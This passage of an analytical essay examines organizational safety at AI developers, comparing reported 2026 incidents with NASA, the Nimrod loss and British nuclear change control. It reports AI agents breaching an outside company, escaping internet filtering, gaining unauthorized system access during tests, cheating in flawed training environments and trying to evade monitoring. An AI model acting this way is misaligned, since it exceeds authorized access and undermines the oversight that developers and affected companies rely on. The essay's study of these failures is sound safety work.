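The decision on 27 June looks like normalization of deviance, because people recognized strange behavior and judged it tolerable. But Vaughan's theory is about repeated acceptance, and OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. The events of early July look more like a failure to pass on information. One group had seen agents communicating, while the leaders handling the incident didn't know how much this mattered. Vaughan described a similar problem at NASA, where dividing work between groups kept people from seeing the whole danger.

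Monitoring was also uneven. OpenAI had reported monitoring almost all of its internal coding traffic, but its automated checks of models' written reasoning had focused on coding rather than research workloads such as this test. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate after learning what the agents had done, so the system might perform worse against a new kind of attack.

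OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause activity and to build tools that let responders stop evaluations across the company. If staff receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is probably the most important organizational change, because responders would now need a good reason to let an evaluation continue after such an alert. In June they let the evaluation run because they saw no need to stop it.

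Most of OpenAI's other changes concern networks, monitoring and training. Technical changes can be necessary but leave the organization's habits in place. In a review published by SpaceRef, observers of NASA's recovery from the *Columbia* accident wrote that the agency's leaders had focused on 15 recommendations for returning to flight and missed the organizational problems that investigators kept finding.

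OpenAI doesn't attribute any of the decisions before the attack to a deadline or to competition. It says its network controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. This may describe an ordinary engineering compromise, since researchers need software packages for their work, but a manager under pressure to deliver results could describe a reduced safety margin in the same words.

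The outside investigation can't settle the question either. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied what the agents did and why, but the agreed scope left out OpenAI's own investigation process and planned remedies. Most of the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later, after the missed warnings. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The public account of who knew what inside OpenAI therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

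### Anthropic's checks fell behind its output

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. An outside company's test environment had an internet connection that should have been closed. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

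Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the organization more fully than OpenAI's report does. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. A training environment sets tasks for a model and rewards it for completing them. If a task has a loophole or can't be completed honestly, the model may learn to cheat. Automated checks flagged suspicious environments for human review, but flaws began to appear faster than staff could filter out or fix them. Some reviewers also wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

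For tests run by outside companies, Anthropic had mostly relied on one safeguard, setting up the environment correctly. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but usually reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. Anthropic writes that the company-wide security effort it had started in April missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all".

This fits Rasmussen's model better than the OpenAI incident does, because output grew and the checks fell behind. But Anthropic does not explain why it was producing environments so quickly. Competition is an obvious possibility, but Anthropic's researchers may also have needed more varied tasks for a more capable model.

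Other losses of safety margin have no visible connection with production pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for 11 months, until April 2026. A simple software setup mistake could cause this even at a company with no deadlines.

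### The developers also stopped work

Despite production pressure, both companies gave up output for safety several times in 2026. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of cheating. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them during the freeze. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

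After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and stopped its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Some of those environments were still off at the end of August.

OpenAI shut down its internal research model and stopped training it on 25 July. In August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the training meant to prepare its latest models for release, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company was delaying its next model, Astra. On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past OpenAI's internet filtering. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release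 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

These decisions count against the claim that developers can't resist commercial pressure. They are less clearly evidence against Rasmussen, who expected a push for safety to move work back from the limit for a while. OpenAI's long pauses came after its agents' attack on another company had become public and begun to attract legal attention. A company might stop then because it is worried about safety, lawsuits or its reputation. After the alert on 27 June, which came with no publicity, the evaluation continued.

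Anthropic's February and April decisions are stronger contrary evidence, because the company stopped work over problems that outsiders didn't know about. But Anthropic chose to disclose these decisions after its own incidents had become public, and readers can't tell how often its staff found a similar problem and kept going.

### From competition to an accident

To blame production pressure for Anthropic's July incidents, someone would have to show that each step in a chain of causes led to the next:

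| Step | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Competition made Anthropic produce environments faster | Anthropic reports both competition and faster production | Evidence that connects them |
| Faster production let more flaws into training | Flaws outpaced the checks in spring 2026 | The share of flawed environments when production was slower |
| Flawed environments made models willing to cause harm | An experiment produced this effect | A test with the mix of environments in real training |
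| That willingness led to the incidents | Anthropic suspects that it contributed | A way to separate it from the misconfigured tests |

In the experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, the model attacked outside computer systems and tried to evade monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that flawed environments can make a model dangerous. But Anthropic chose all 80 for their flaws, whereas only a minority of its normal environments had problems.

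If, for example, each of the four steps independently had a 70% chance of being true, the whole chain would have a 24% chance. Production pressure could also have contributed in other ways, such as by leaving less time to check the outside company's test environment. Anthropic's account neither confirms nor rules this out.

A developer could look for better evidence in its own records. If reviewers dismissed 10% of flags in quiet weeks and 25% in the weeks before a training run, and rechecking showed that the extra dismissals were mostly mistakes, pressure would be a much more convincing explanation. The developer would still have to allow for other differences, such as harder environments arriving just before a run. It should also interview the reviewers and their managers separately, since Gehman got opposite answers from those two groups at NASA.

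## When should a change in the organization reopen the safety case?

Production pressure can weaken safeguards without anyone deciding that it should, but someone has to approve a reorganization and set its date, so a company can examine its effect on safety beforehand. Britain requires its nuclear companies to do this. Its Ministry of Defence did not do it well enough in the years before it lost a Nimrod surveillance aircraft.

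### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The RAF's Board of Inquiry, quoted in King's College London's *The challenges of an air safety culture and delivering air power*, concluded that fuel had either overflowed or leaked. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review, explained in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that fuel could have touched 400-degree pipes in the bottom of the fuselage at any time. He describes the lack of alarm over the fleet's fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s as normalization of deviance.

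The manufacturer BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years, until March 2005, and cost over £400,000, according to passages of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case missed the key dangers and left many of the hazards it listed unresolved. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

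They were also working in an organization that kept changing. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's 2009 review, traces the changes to a defence review in 1998. The part of the ministry that supported the aircraft had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years, and in 2002 the ministry began a programme to cut staff by 20–40%. The chapter lists ten reorganizations and initiatives, and then ten more "waves of change". Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan required more flying, and delays to the Nimrod's replacement kept old aircraft in service longer.

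In July 1998, a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and that their experience was declining. Officials dismissed this as emotive "crew-room level" comment. The inspectorate and the post of RAF Chief Engineer later disappeared in the reorganizations. The ministry also removed a senior level of airworthiness supervision above the Nimrod project leader, George Baber, who told the review that he felt "abandoned". His team was responsible for the safety case, but also had to deliver savings, reorganize itself and support two wars.

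Haddon-Cave found that these pressures were a significant cause of the loss, and that they partly explained Baber's failures without excusing them. The hot pipes and the history of leaks were older than the cuts, so the reorganizations didn't create the hazard, but they weakened the people and offices that might have found it. A team with more time might still have believed that the aircraft was safe. But the ministry had received a specific warning about staffing and then cut further, which makes Haddon-Cave's explanation more convincing than a general complaint about budgets would be.

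### The nuclear baseline

In Britain, Licence Condition 36 requires every company with a nuclear site licence to keep enough money and staff to operate safely, and to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. The regulator, ONR, can order a company to halt such a change. ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors, explains that the condition applies to the whole company, including its headquarters.

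To judge a change, the company needs a record of the organization it is changing. This record, the nuclear baseline, sets out the roles that could affect nuclear safety, how many people each needs, and what skills they must have. ONR calls it an expression of the "people safety case". The baseline covers maintenance staff and people who write safety cases as well as managers. The company has to show that every role is filled and that the people in these roles have time to do the work. Nobody should both carry out an activity and oversee it.

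An organization can have more people than its baseline requires and still have gaps in that baseline. The Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), a guide that the industry maintains with ONR, gives an example. Four people share a policy role that needs only one, while the safety manager and both senior engineers are about to retire and the organization has no plans to replace them.

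A company grades each proposed change by how much harm it could do if the company planned it badly or carried it out badly. ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) gives an illustrative scale:

| Category | Possible effect on nuclear safety | Example | What happens beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Major reduction | Outsourcing an important safety function on a large scale | ONR has to agree |
| 2 | Significant reduction | A large cut to a team with a safety role | ONR gets at least 20 working days' notice and can require its agreement |
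| 3 | Minor reduction | A small cut to a team | The company enters it in a register, which inspectors sample |
| 4 | Negligible or none | Staff leaving when a project ends | The company enters it in the same register |

The company has to grade each change without counting its planned precautions. Otherwise, a manager could put a large staff cut in a low category by promising training, and the change would then get too little scrutiny for anyone to notice if the training never happened. ONR also warns against "salami slicing", in which a company divides a major change into small ones and assesses each separately. The ministry's 20 initiatives might each have looked tolerable on their own.

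For the more significant changes, the company writes a risk assessment and a plan, and an independent person challenges them. The company may set hold points, where the change stops until managers have evidence that the previous stage worked. After the change, it watches leading indicators such as unfinished training and maintenance backlogs. ONR also counts overtime as a leading indicator, while the Safety Directors Forum lists it as lagging. Either way, rising overtime after a staff cut would be a good reason to look at the safety case again.

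### Chemical plants and other major hazards

In 1992, a fire killed five employees of Hickson & Welch, a chemical company in Castleford, England, during the cleaning of a vessel that contained unstable sludge. The company had recently restructured, and the inexperienced team leaders who organized the job reported to an overworked area manager. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the case in *Organisational change and major accident hazards* (2003), its guidance for companies that run hazardous plants.

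HSE distinguishes the risks of the new organization from the risks of making the change. A company with fewer staff may have enough people once everyone has settled in, but they have more work during the change because they also have to train, write new procedures and hand over their tasks. To check the new organization, the company lists every task each affected person does, including emergency duties and paperwork, and identifies who will do it after the change. It also works through possible emergencies, because a team large enough for normal work may be too small to handle them.

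Some tasks don't appear in any job description. For example, an experienced technician may call the next shift about a suspect valve simply because she always has. HSE therefore advises companies to involve staff, start measuring before the change, and review its effects six months to a year later. They should also be ready to reverse the change.

These sites have safety reports, which are similar to safety cases. *Review of safety reports*, part of the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, requires a company to review its report before modifying the plant in a way that could have significant consequences for major accidents, but after a change to its safety management system with such consequences. That system covers organization and personnel, according to HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*. In its guidance, HSE asks companies to assess the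 risks before the change. This order is better because a review afterwards could find that the company needs a specialist who has already left.

### Reorganizations at AI developers

OpenAI has changed its safety organization repeatedly. In July 2023, it announced a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI divided the work among other teams. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

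In October 2024, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on readiness for more capable AI, announced in a blog post that he was leaving and that the company was dispersing his team. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for such AI. He also gave ordinary reasons for leaving, such as wanting to publish more freely. In February 2026, the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which explained the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI called this a routine reorganization.

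The leadership of OpenAI's Preparedness team changed too. This team assesses whether models could cause severe harm, and its work informs decisions about releasing them. OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Madry, to other research in July 2024, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025. Other people took on the duties in between.

In October 2025, OpenAI also turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its non-profit foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had reviewed the plan, and Delaware's required that a safety committee of the non-profit keep the power to halt a model's release. Outside officials therefore checked who could block a release after the reorganization, much as a nuclear regulator would. They had the authority to do so because OpenAI began as a charity, which most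 AI developers did not.

These accounts establish that people and teams moved, but not that any safeguard became weaker. Leike's complaint is the strongest evidence because he ran the team and said it was short of something it needed, but he was also leaving after a disagreement with the company's leaders. Without a list of the safeguards that depended on each team, outsiders can't tell which changes were important losses and which only altered the organization chart.

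A reorganization can also add capacity. When Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, it presumably strengthened that work. Even so, the Safety Directors Forum counts additions to a company's core capability as changes that may need scrutiny. One possible reason is that newcomers take up experienced colleagues' time. If each engineer needed two hours of help a week, the total would be 300 hours a week, or between seven and eight full-time jobs. Security could be worse for a month and then better for years. Anthropic would also need to check whether the engineers had been looking after anything important in their old teams.

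### What the law requires when a company reorganizes

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons for the change. The framework must also describe the internal governance that puts its commitments into practice.

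The duty to publish arises when a company changes its framework, so a reorganization alone doesn't trigger it. If a framework requires a safety committee to review every release, a company that abolishes the committee has to amend the framework or break it. If the framework requires only that "appropriate senior staff" review releases, the company can abolish the committee without amending it. The law therefore gives outsiders more warning of changes at companies that describe their organizations precisely, which gives companies a reason to be vague.

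The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is somewhat closer to the nuclear approach. Signatories agree to define who is responsible for managing severe risks and to give those people enough staff, money and computing power. They also agree to reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a framework's adequacy, or their own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. They must record what changed in each update and why, and give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

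Cutting a review team could provide such grounds, but the signatory decides whether it does. The Code doesn't list reorganizations as a trigger, and it doesn't require companies to grade them or notify the AI Office beforehand. Neither SB 53 nor the Code gives a regulator the power to halt a reorganization, as ONR can.

### Screening a cut in reviewers

A safety case could specify which organizational changes should reopen it. Each claim about people would come with a list of the role, number of people, skills, workload and authority it depends on. Anyone planning a change would then answer four questions.

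1. Does any claim, or any assumption that someone is supposed to monitor, depend on this role or on the amount of work it receives? If not, the company records the change and goes ahead.
2. Would the existing evidence still support the claim if the change went badly? If so, an independent person confirms this, and the company monitors the result.
3. If the evidence would no longer be enough, can the company find new evidence or add another safeguard? It reopens that claim, and every claim above it, before making the change.
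4. Does the change affect who can stop the model, or who accepts the remaining risk? If so, the decision-maker reconsiders the whole case.

The coding agent shows how this would work. In the earlier example, 25 reviewers read half of its 1,000 daily changes carefully, catching 80% of the harmful ones, and glanced at the rest, catching 20%, for an average of 50%. A manager proposes to cut the team to 15, who could read 300 changes carefully:

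average detection = (300 × 0.8 + 700 × 0.2) ÷ 1,000 = 38%

If 10 of the day's changes are harmful, the number that get through rises from 5 to 6.2. A claim that reviewers catch at least 45% of harmful changes would then be false, so the company would have to reopen it. The company could still make the cut if an automated check caught enough of the remaining harmful changes for the broader claim that this one supports to hold, but it would need evidence that the check catches the ones reviewers miss.

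The manager could instead remove two reviewers at a time, lowering detection by only 2.4 percentage points at each step. If the company reopened a claim only after a drop of 5 points, five such steps would take the team from 25 to 15 without anyone reviewing the case. The company therefore has to compare current staffing with staffing at the last full review, not with last month's.

A rise in the agent's output can do the same damage even if the organization chart doesn't change, and this is probably the more common danger at an AI developer. The Safety Directors Forum gives initiatives that significantly increase a department's workload as an example of changes that may need assessment. A developer should treat a more productive agent as such an initiative.

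Numbers can't capture every change. Suppose the safety officer who can suspend the agent starts reporting to the head of product instead of the chief executive. The detection rate stays at 50%, but the records of past suspensions come from the old arrangement, so they no longer show that the officer can stop a profitable project. One of ONR's examples of a risky change is a head of safety losing a seat on the board.

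The same test would give different results for different changes at OpenAI. Replacing the head of Preparedness would raise the fourth question if that person advised on whether to accept a model's risks. Dissolving the Superalignment team would matter much more to a safety case that relied on the team's research to control the next model than to one that didn't. The Mission Alignment team might not appear in any of the safety case's claims.

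The screening can only find dependencies that somebody has listed. Walkerton's health unit depended on reports from Ontario's public laboratories, but the people who decided to close the laboratories belonged to a different organization. A developer planning to change a team should ask both the team and the users of its work what they would lose.

### Would this freeze a fast-growing company?

Nuclear companies don't send every organizational change to a committee. The Safety Directors Forum suggests that its full process may not be needed for replacing one qualified person with another or covering a short absence. It wants low-category changes to get independent approval promptly and "with minimum bureaucracy". A similar approach could help AI developers, whose managers might object that they reorganize every few weeks and would fall behind if they had to wait for a committee each time.

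Suppose a developer makes 200 organizational changes a year. For 160 of them, the first question takes ten minutes and finds no dependency. Another 32 need two hours each, and 8 need three days each. Reviewing all 200 would take about 280 hours, or seven weeks of one person's time. If most changes needed three days, the objection would be much stronger, but the developer would also be constantly altering the basis of its safety case.

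Resignations are harder to handle because a company can't always assess them in advance. It can identify the roles that only one person can fill and train a deputy for each. If someone in such a role leaves suddenly, the company would treat any safety claim that depends on the role as unsupported until the deputy takes over, and restrict the model in the meantime if the claim is important enough.

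ONR accepts that companies building their first nuclear plant grow quickly and may not get their organization "right first time". This precedent is only partly reassuring for AI developers, because they grow while hundreds of people are already using their models internally. A company building its first reactor has no reactor running yet, and ONR usually wants about 12 months' experience of the company's change process before deciding on a licence.

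The company can reorganize quickly without accepting more risk by slowing the coding agent down. Fifteen reviewers would still catch 50% of harmful changes if the agent produced 600 changes a day instead of 1,000. The manager could cut the review team on Monday, hold the agent at 600, and raise the limit once a trial with planted faults supported it. Product teams would dislike this, but the output they lost would be output that the smaller team can no longer check.

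A bigger worry is that managers would ignore the process. The Safety Directors Forum reports that British nuclear companies still assess many changes only after making them, because senior managers don't follow the rules. HSE wrote in 2003 that the effects of organizational change were less well understood than those of changes to plant, and that there was no robust, generally accepted method for managing them. The later guidance is much more detailed, but that doesn't show that the grading is accurate. An AI developer could test its own grading by planting faults before a reorganization and again six months later. If a change it had graded as negligible lowered the share of planted faults caught from 50% to 40%, it would know that it had graded the change too low.

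## What evidence about an organization can be checked from outside?

An AI developer can test its own reviewers by planting faults for them to find. Regulators, customers and auditors see the results only if the developer shares them, and must then decide how far to trust those results.

Outsiders can check some claims about an organization much more easily than others. If a company claims to have a strong safety culture, it is hard to know what anyone would see if that were false. If it claims that the safety officer can withdraw a model without the head of product's agreement, an auditor can read the officer's written authority, look up past withdrawals and ask for a drill. A safety case should therefore express general claims about culture as claims about what particular people do.

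### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | What it can show | How a company could make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing and authority records | Who holds each safety role and what they may decide | Fill roles on paper with people who have no time for them |
| Decision logs | Whether people use their authority, and what happens next | Settle disagreements off the record |
| Drills | Whether people can act in time | Warn staff beforehand or choose an easy scenario |
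| Incident and near-miss reports | What goes wrong in ordinary work | Reward low numbers, so that staff stop reporting |
| Safety-culture surveys | What staff think their managers care about | Press staff to answer favourably |
| Interviews | How people really work, and why they made a decision | Choose or coach the people interviewed |
| Whistleblower reports | Problems that managers deny or don't know about | Punish people who speak up |
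| Audits | Whether the records match what people do | Narrow the scope, or hire an auditor who wants more business |

A decision log contains only what somebody chose to enter, so an auditor should start with the monitoring software's own records. She could pick 30 alerts from them at random and trace each one to a decision. If staff had left 10% of alerts without a recorded decision, she would have a 96% chance of finding at least one such alert. She would also find alerts that staff had seen and dismissed, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June before the attack on Hugging Face.

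Counts of reported incidents can mislead because staff don't report every incident. Suppose one company has 20 incidents and its staff report five, while another has 15 and its staff report nine. The second company is safer but files more reports. An auditor could estimate how much each company's staff leave out by comparing their reports with automatic records.

Auditors and interviewers also bring their own beliefs. *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety* (Reiman and Rollenhagen, 2011) describes research on Swedish accident investigators. Those in some industries, such as rail, tended to blame individuals, while others paid more attention to working conditions. Staff often depart from written rules, so an investigator should also look at several ordinary days to see whether what staff did on the day of the accident was unusual.

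### Do safety surveys predict accidents?

Researchers have studied safety climate surveys more thoroughly than most of these kinds of evidence. These surveys measure employees' perceptions of their organization's safety policies, procedures and practices. In the meta-analysis *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009), safety knowledge and motivation had the strongest relationships with safe behavior, closely followed by safety climate.

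The relationship with accidents is weaker. Across six studies, Christian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between an organization's climate and its accidents and injuries. The correlation would be 0 if the two were unrelated and −1 if a better climate always went with proportionally fewer accidents and injuries.

But many such studies compare a survey with injuries that happened before it. Employees who have just seen a colleague break an arm may rate their company's safety lower, so the injury could explain the survey result. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, separated the two orders of events:

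| What came first | Correlation | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| The survey, then injuries | −0.24 | 11 |
| Injuries, then the survey | −0.29 | 10 |

Injuries therefore predicted climate slightly better than climate predicted injuries, though the difference is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke found that climate was the better predictor. Each could plausibly affect the other, and both effects could occur at once.

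A correlation of −0.24 is too weak to be much use in judging one company. If climate and injuries both followed a bell curve, about 58% of workplaces with a below-average climate would have above-average injuries, compared with 42% of the others. The result varied so much between studies that Beus and colleagues could not rule out workplaces where the relationship is absent or reversed. The correlation weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods, so an old survey is weaker evidence than a recent one. Perceived management commitment to safety was the most robust predictor of injuries.

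Under-reporting adds to the uncertainty. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees may leave up to two-thirds of workplace injuries unreported, for reasons such as fear of discipline. If people report least where the climate is worst, the true relationship between climate and injuries could be stronger than the measured one.

Most of these injuries are also a poor guide to catastrophe, since accidents such as tripping on a staircase rarely have anything to do with reactor design. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (2014) used more relevant measures to study American nuclear plants. In the summer of 2010, Morrow, Koves and Barnes surveyed 2,876 people at 63 sites, 97% of the country's total. They compared each site's average survey score with 11 measures of its performance in the same year and the next.

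The statistically significant correlations for the overall score ranged from −0.26 to −0.45. Sites with better scores had fewer unplanned reactor shutdowns, with a correlation of −0.37 in 2010 and −0.27 in 2011. Morrow and colleagues describe the relationships as generally stronger in the year of the survey, but for the overall score, 6 of the 11 measures correlated more strongly the year after. That is mildly encouraging for using surveys as a warning. Reverse causation is still a problem, because a plant already in trouble in 2010 would probably have had both a poor survey and a poor 2011, so Morrow and colleagues make no causal claim.

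Their results also give reason to avoid asking employees about their own responsibility for safety. Employees rated such statements 6.54 out of 7 on average, and the ratings were unrelated to most of the performance measures. Questions about whether colleagues promptly identify and report problems were more useful. Sites that scored badly on this "questioning attitude" tended to have more employees taking safety concerns to the regulator, with correlations of −0.41 that year and −0.48 the next.

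None of these studies covers AI developers, so a good survey score should add very little support to a developer's claim that it is safe. A sudden fall in one team's score would still be a good reason to interview that team.

### Watching the assumptions

Organizations can also collect a lot of data without learning much. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, reports that NASA's shuttle program was gathering 600 metrics a month just before the loss of *Columbia*, and that none helped to predict it. She thinks decades of looking for a few indicators that work in every company have produced little progress. She proposes listing the assumptions that a particular system's safety depends on and looking for signs that each one is weakening.

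The coding agent example can illustrate the several parts of her method. Suppose the safety case assumes that each reviewer has at most 40 changes to read a day.

- A shaping action helps to keep the assumption true. The company could have its software refuse new changes once the queue is full.
- A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail. The company could train engineers from other teams as reserve reviewers.
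- A signpost is a foreseeable event that calls for a planned response. Before a new model arrives, the company would repeat its trial with planted faults.
- Assumption checking looks for changes that nobody planned. Somebody would compare the number of changes with the number of reviewers every week.

The leading indicator here is the number of changes per reviewer, and the company should decide beforehand what it will do when that number reaches 35 and 40. At Bhopal, auditors found two years before the gas leak that many safety devices were inoperable or inadequate, and they described most of the practices that led directly to the accident. Union Carbide never made sure that anyone corrected these problems. When staff switched off the refrigeration, they also raised the alarm's temperature threshold. An outsider should therefore ask for the history of each alarm threshold as well as its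 current value.

Leveson decides what to monitor by asking whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. This keeps people from dismissing a danger because of an invented probability. But nearly any assumption about people could fail, so the list is long, and a company with limited staff still has to decide what to check daily and what to check once a year.

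### Metrics for an AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues propose that the developer they analysed show auditors its monitoring coverage, the time from an alert to an intervention, the volume of the agent's code compared with the reviewers' capacity, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to the agent's permissions and isolation rules. A developer can easily collect most of these metrics because its software already records the events.

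Each metric needs a careful definition. If a developer monitors 99% of its coding sessions but none of its research sessions, which make up a fifth of the total, it monitors about 79% of all sessions. Even with a median response time of 12 minutes, one alert could have waited all weekend. Managers could also make exceptions look new by closing and reopening them every month, so an auditor would need to count the total time each exception had been open. Review quality is harder to fake if outsiders plant the faults that reviewers are meant to find and choose the day of the test.

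Publishing everything could help an attacker by revealing which sessions nobody monitors. Carlucci and colleagues therefore recommend that developers publish aggregated or redacted figures and give the full data confidentially to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted company. This is a sensible compromise, but the public would then have to trust the auditor instead of the developer, so the auditor's independence is very important.

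### Putting organizations into risk models

Some engineers have tried to include organizational evidence in probabilistic risk models, which calculate the chance of an accident from the chances of the events leading to it. In the 2000s, Norwegian researchers developed one such method, BORA, for leaks on offshore oil and gas platforms. It starts with the industry's average probability for a failure and adjusts it for local conditions:

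revised probability = average probability × (w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + wₙQₙ)

Each Q is a score for one condition, such as training or workload. A score of 1 is the industry average, and higher scores are worse. Each w is the weight of that condition, and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose reviewers at an average company miss 1% of a certain kind of fault. An analyst gives workload a weight of 0.5, training 0.3 and supervision 0.2. At the company being assessed, workload scores 4 and the other two score 1, which is average, so the multiplier is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.5, and the estimate rises to 2.5%. An analyst who gave workload a weight of only 0.2 and divided the rest between the other two would get 1.6%.

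The main objection is that nobody has the data to show which analyst is right. Leveson notes that methods of this kind rely heavily on expert judgement, and that very little scientific evidence validates probabilistic risk assessment for complex systems that include software and people. Even estimates for hardware can be badly wrong. Boeing assumed that a certain battery failure on the 787 would occur once in 10 million flight hours, and it happened twice in the first 52,000. For AI, there isn't yet an industry average to start the formula with. As with HEART, a developer could use the calculation to choose what to improve first, but not to show that a risk is below a limit.

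### What the rules require

Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice agree to assign responsibility and resources for managing severe risks and to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code lists signs of such a culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal reporting channels that staff use, and no retaliation. These signs are more specific than most statements about culture. But the company usually runs the survey itself, and research on safety climate gives little reason to treat a good result as proof of a healthy culture.

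California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance, and it protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to address it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep anyone who reports through it informed. An engineer who finds a problem by chance may not qualify for this protection and would have to rely on general employment law. The law does not protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

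Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits. Auditors can find that nobody is responsible for a control, but a developer could double its agent's output the week after they leave. Carlucci and colleagues find that current AI rules don't generally require developers to disclose the operational figures that would show such a change.

### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator based inside a company could track these figures between audits. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that a company's rules, safeguards and habits often affect a risk as much as the model does. Outsiders who test only the finished model can't learn whether the company monitors every deployment or how it responds to worrying behavior. The argument is sound, although Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator and so had a stake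 in the idea.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes independent external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consultancy, as an embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may still do good work, but a safety case that cited its findings would have to address this conflict of interest.

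Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, adds that the team has company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication but can ask METR to remove certain information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can tell readers what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. The arrangement with SecureBio, a biosafety group, is weaker, because SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

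In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. His objection matters less for common problems, which a small random sample can reveal. But if staff mishandled 1 alert in 1,000, METR would have to trace about 3,000 alerts to have a 95% chance of finding a mishandled one. At an hour each, that would take all six researchers about three months of full-time work.

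OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access Altman had pledged. He accepts that they may satisfy the White House accord. If they do, a company can comply with the accord while giving outsiders considerably less access than METR has at Anthropic.

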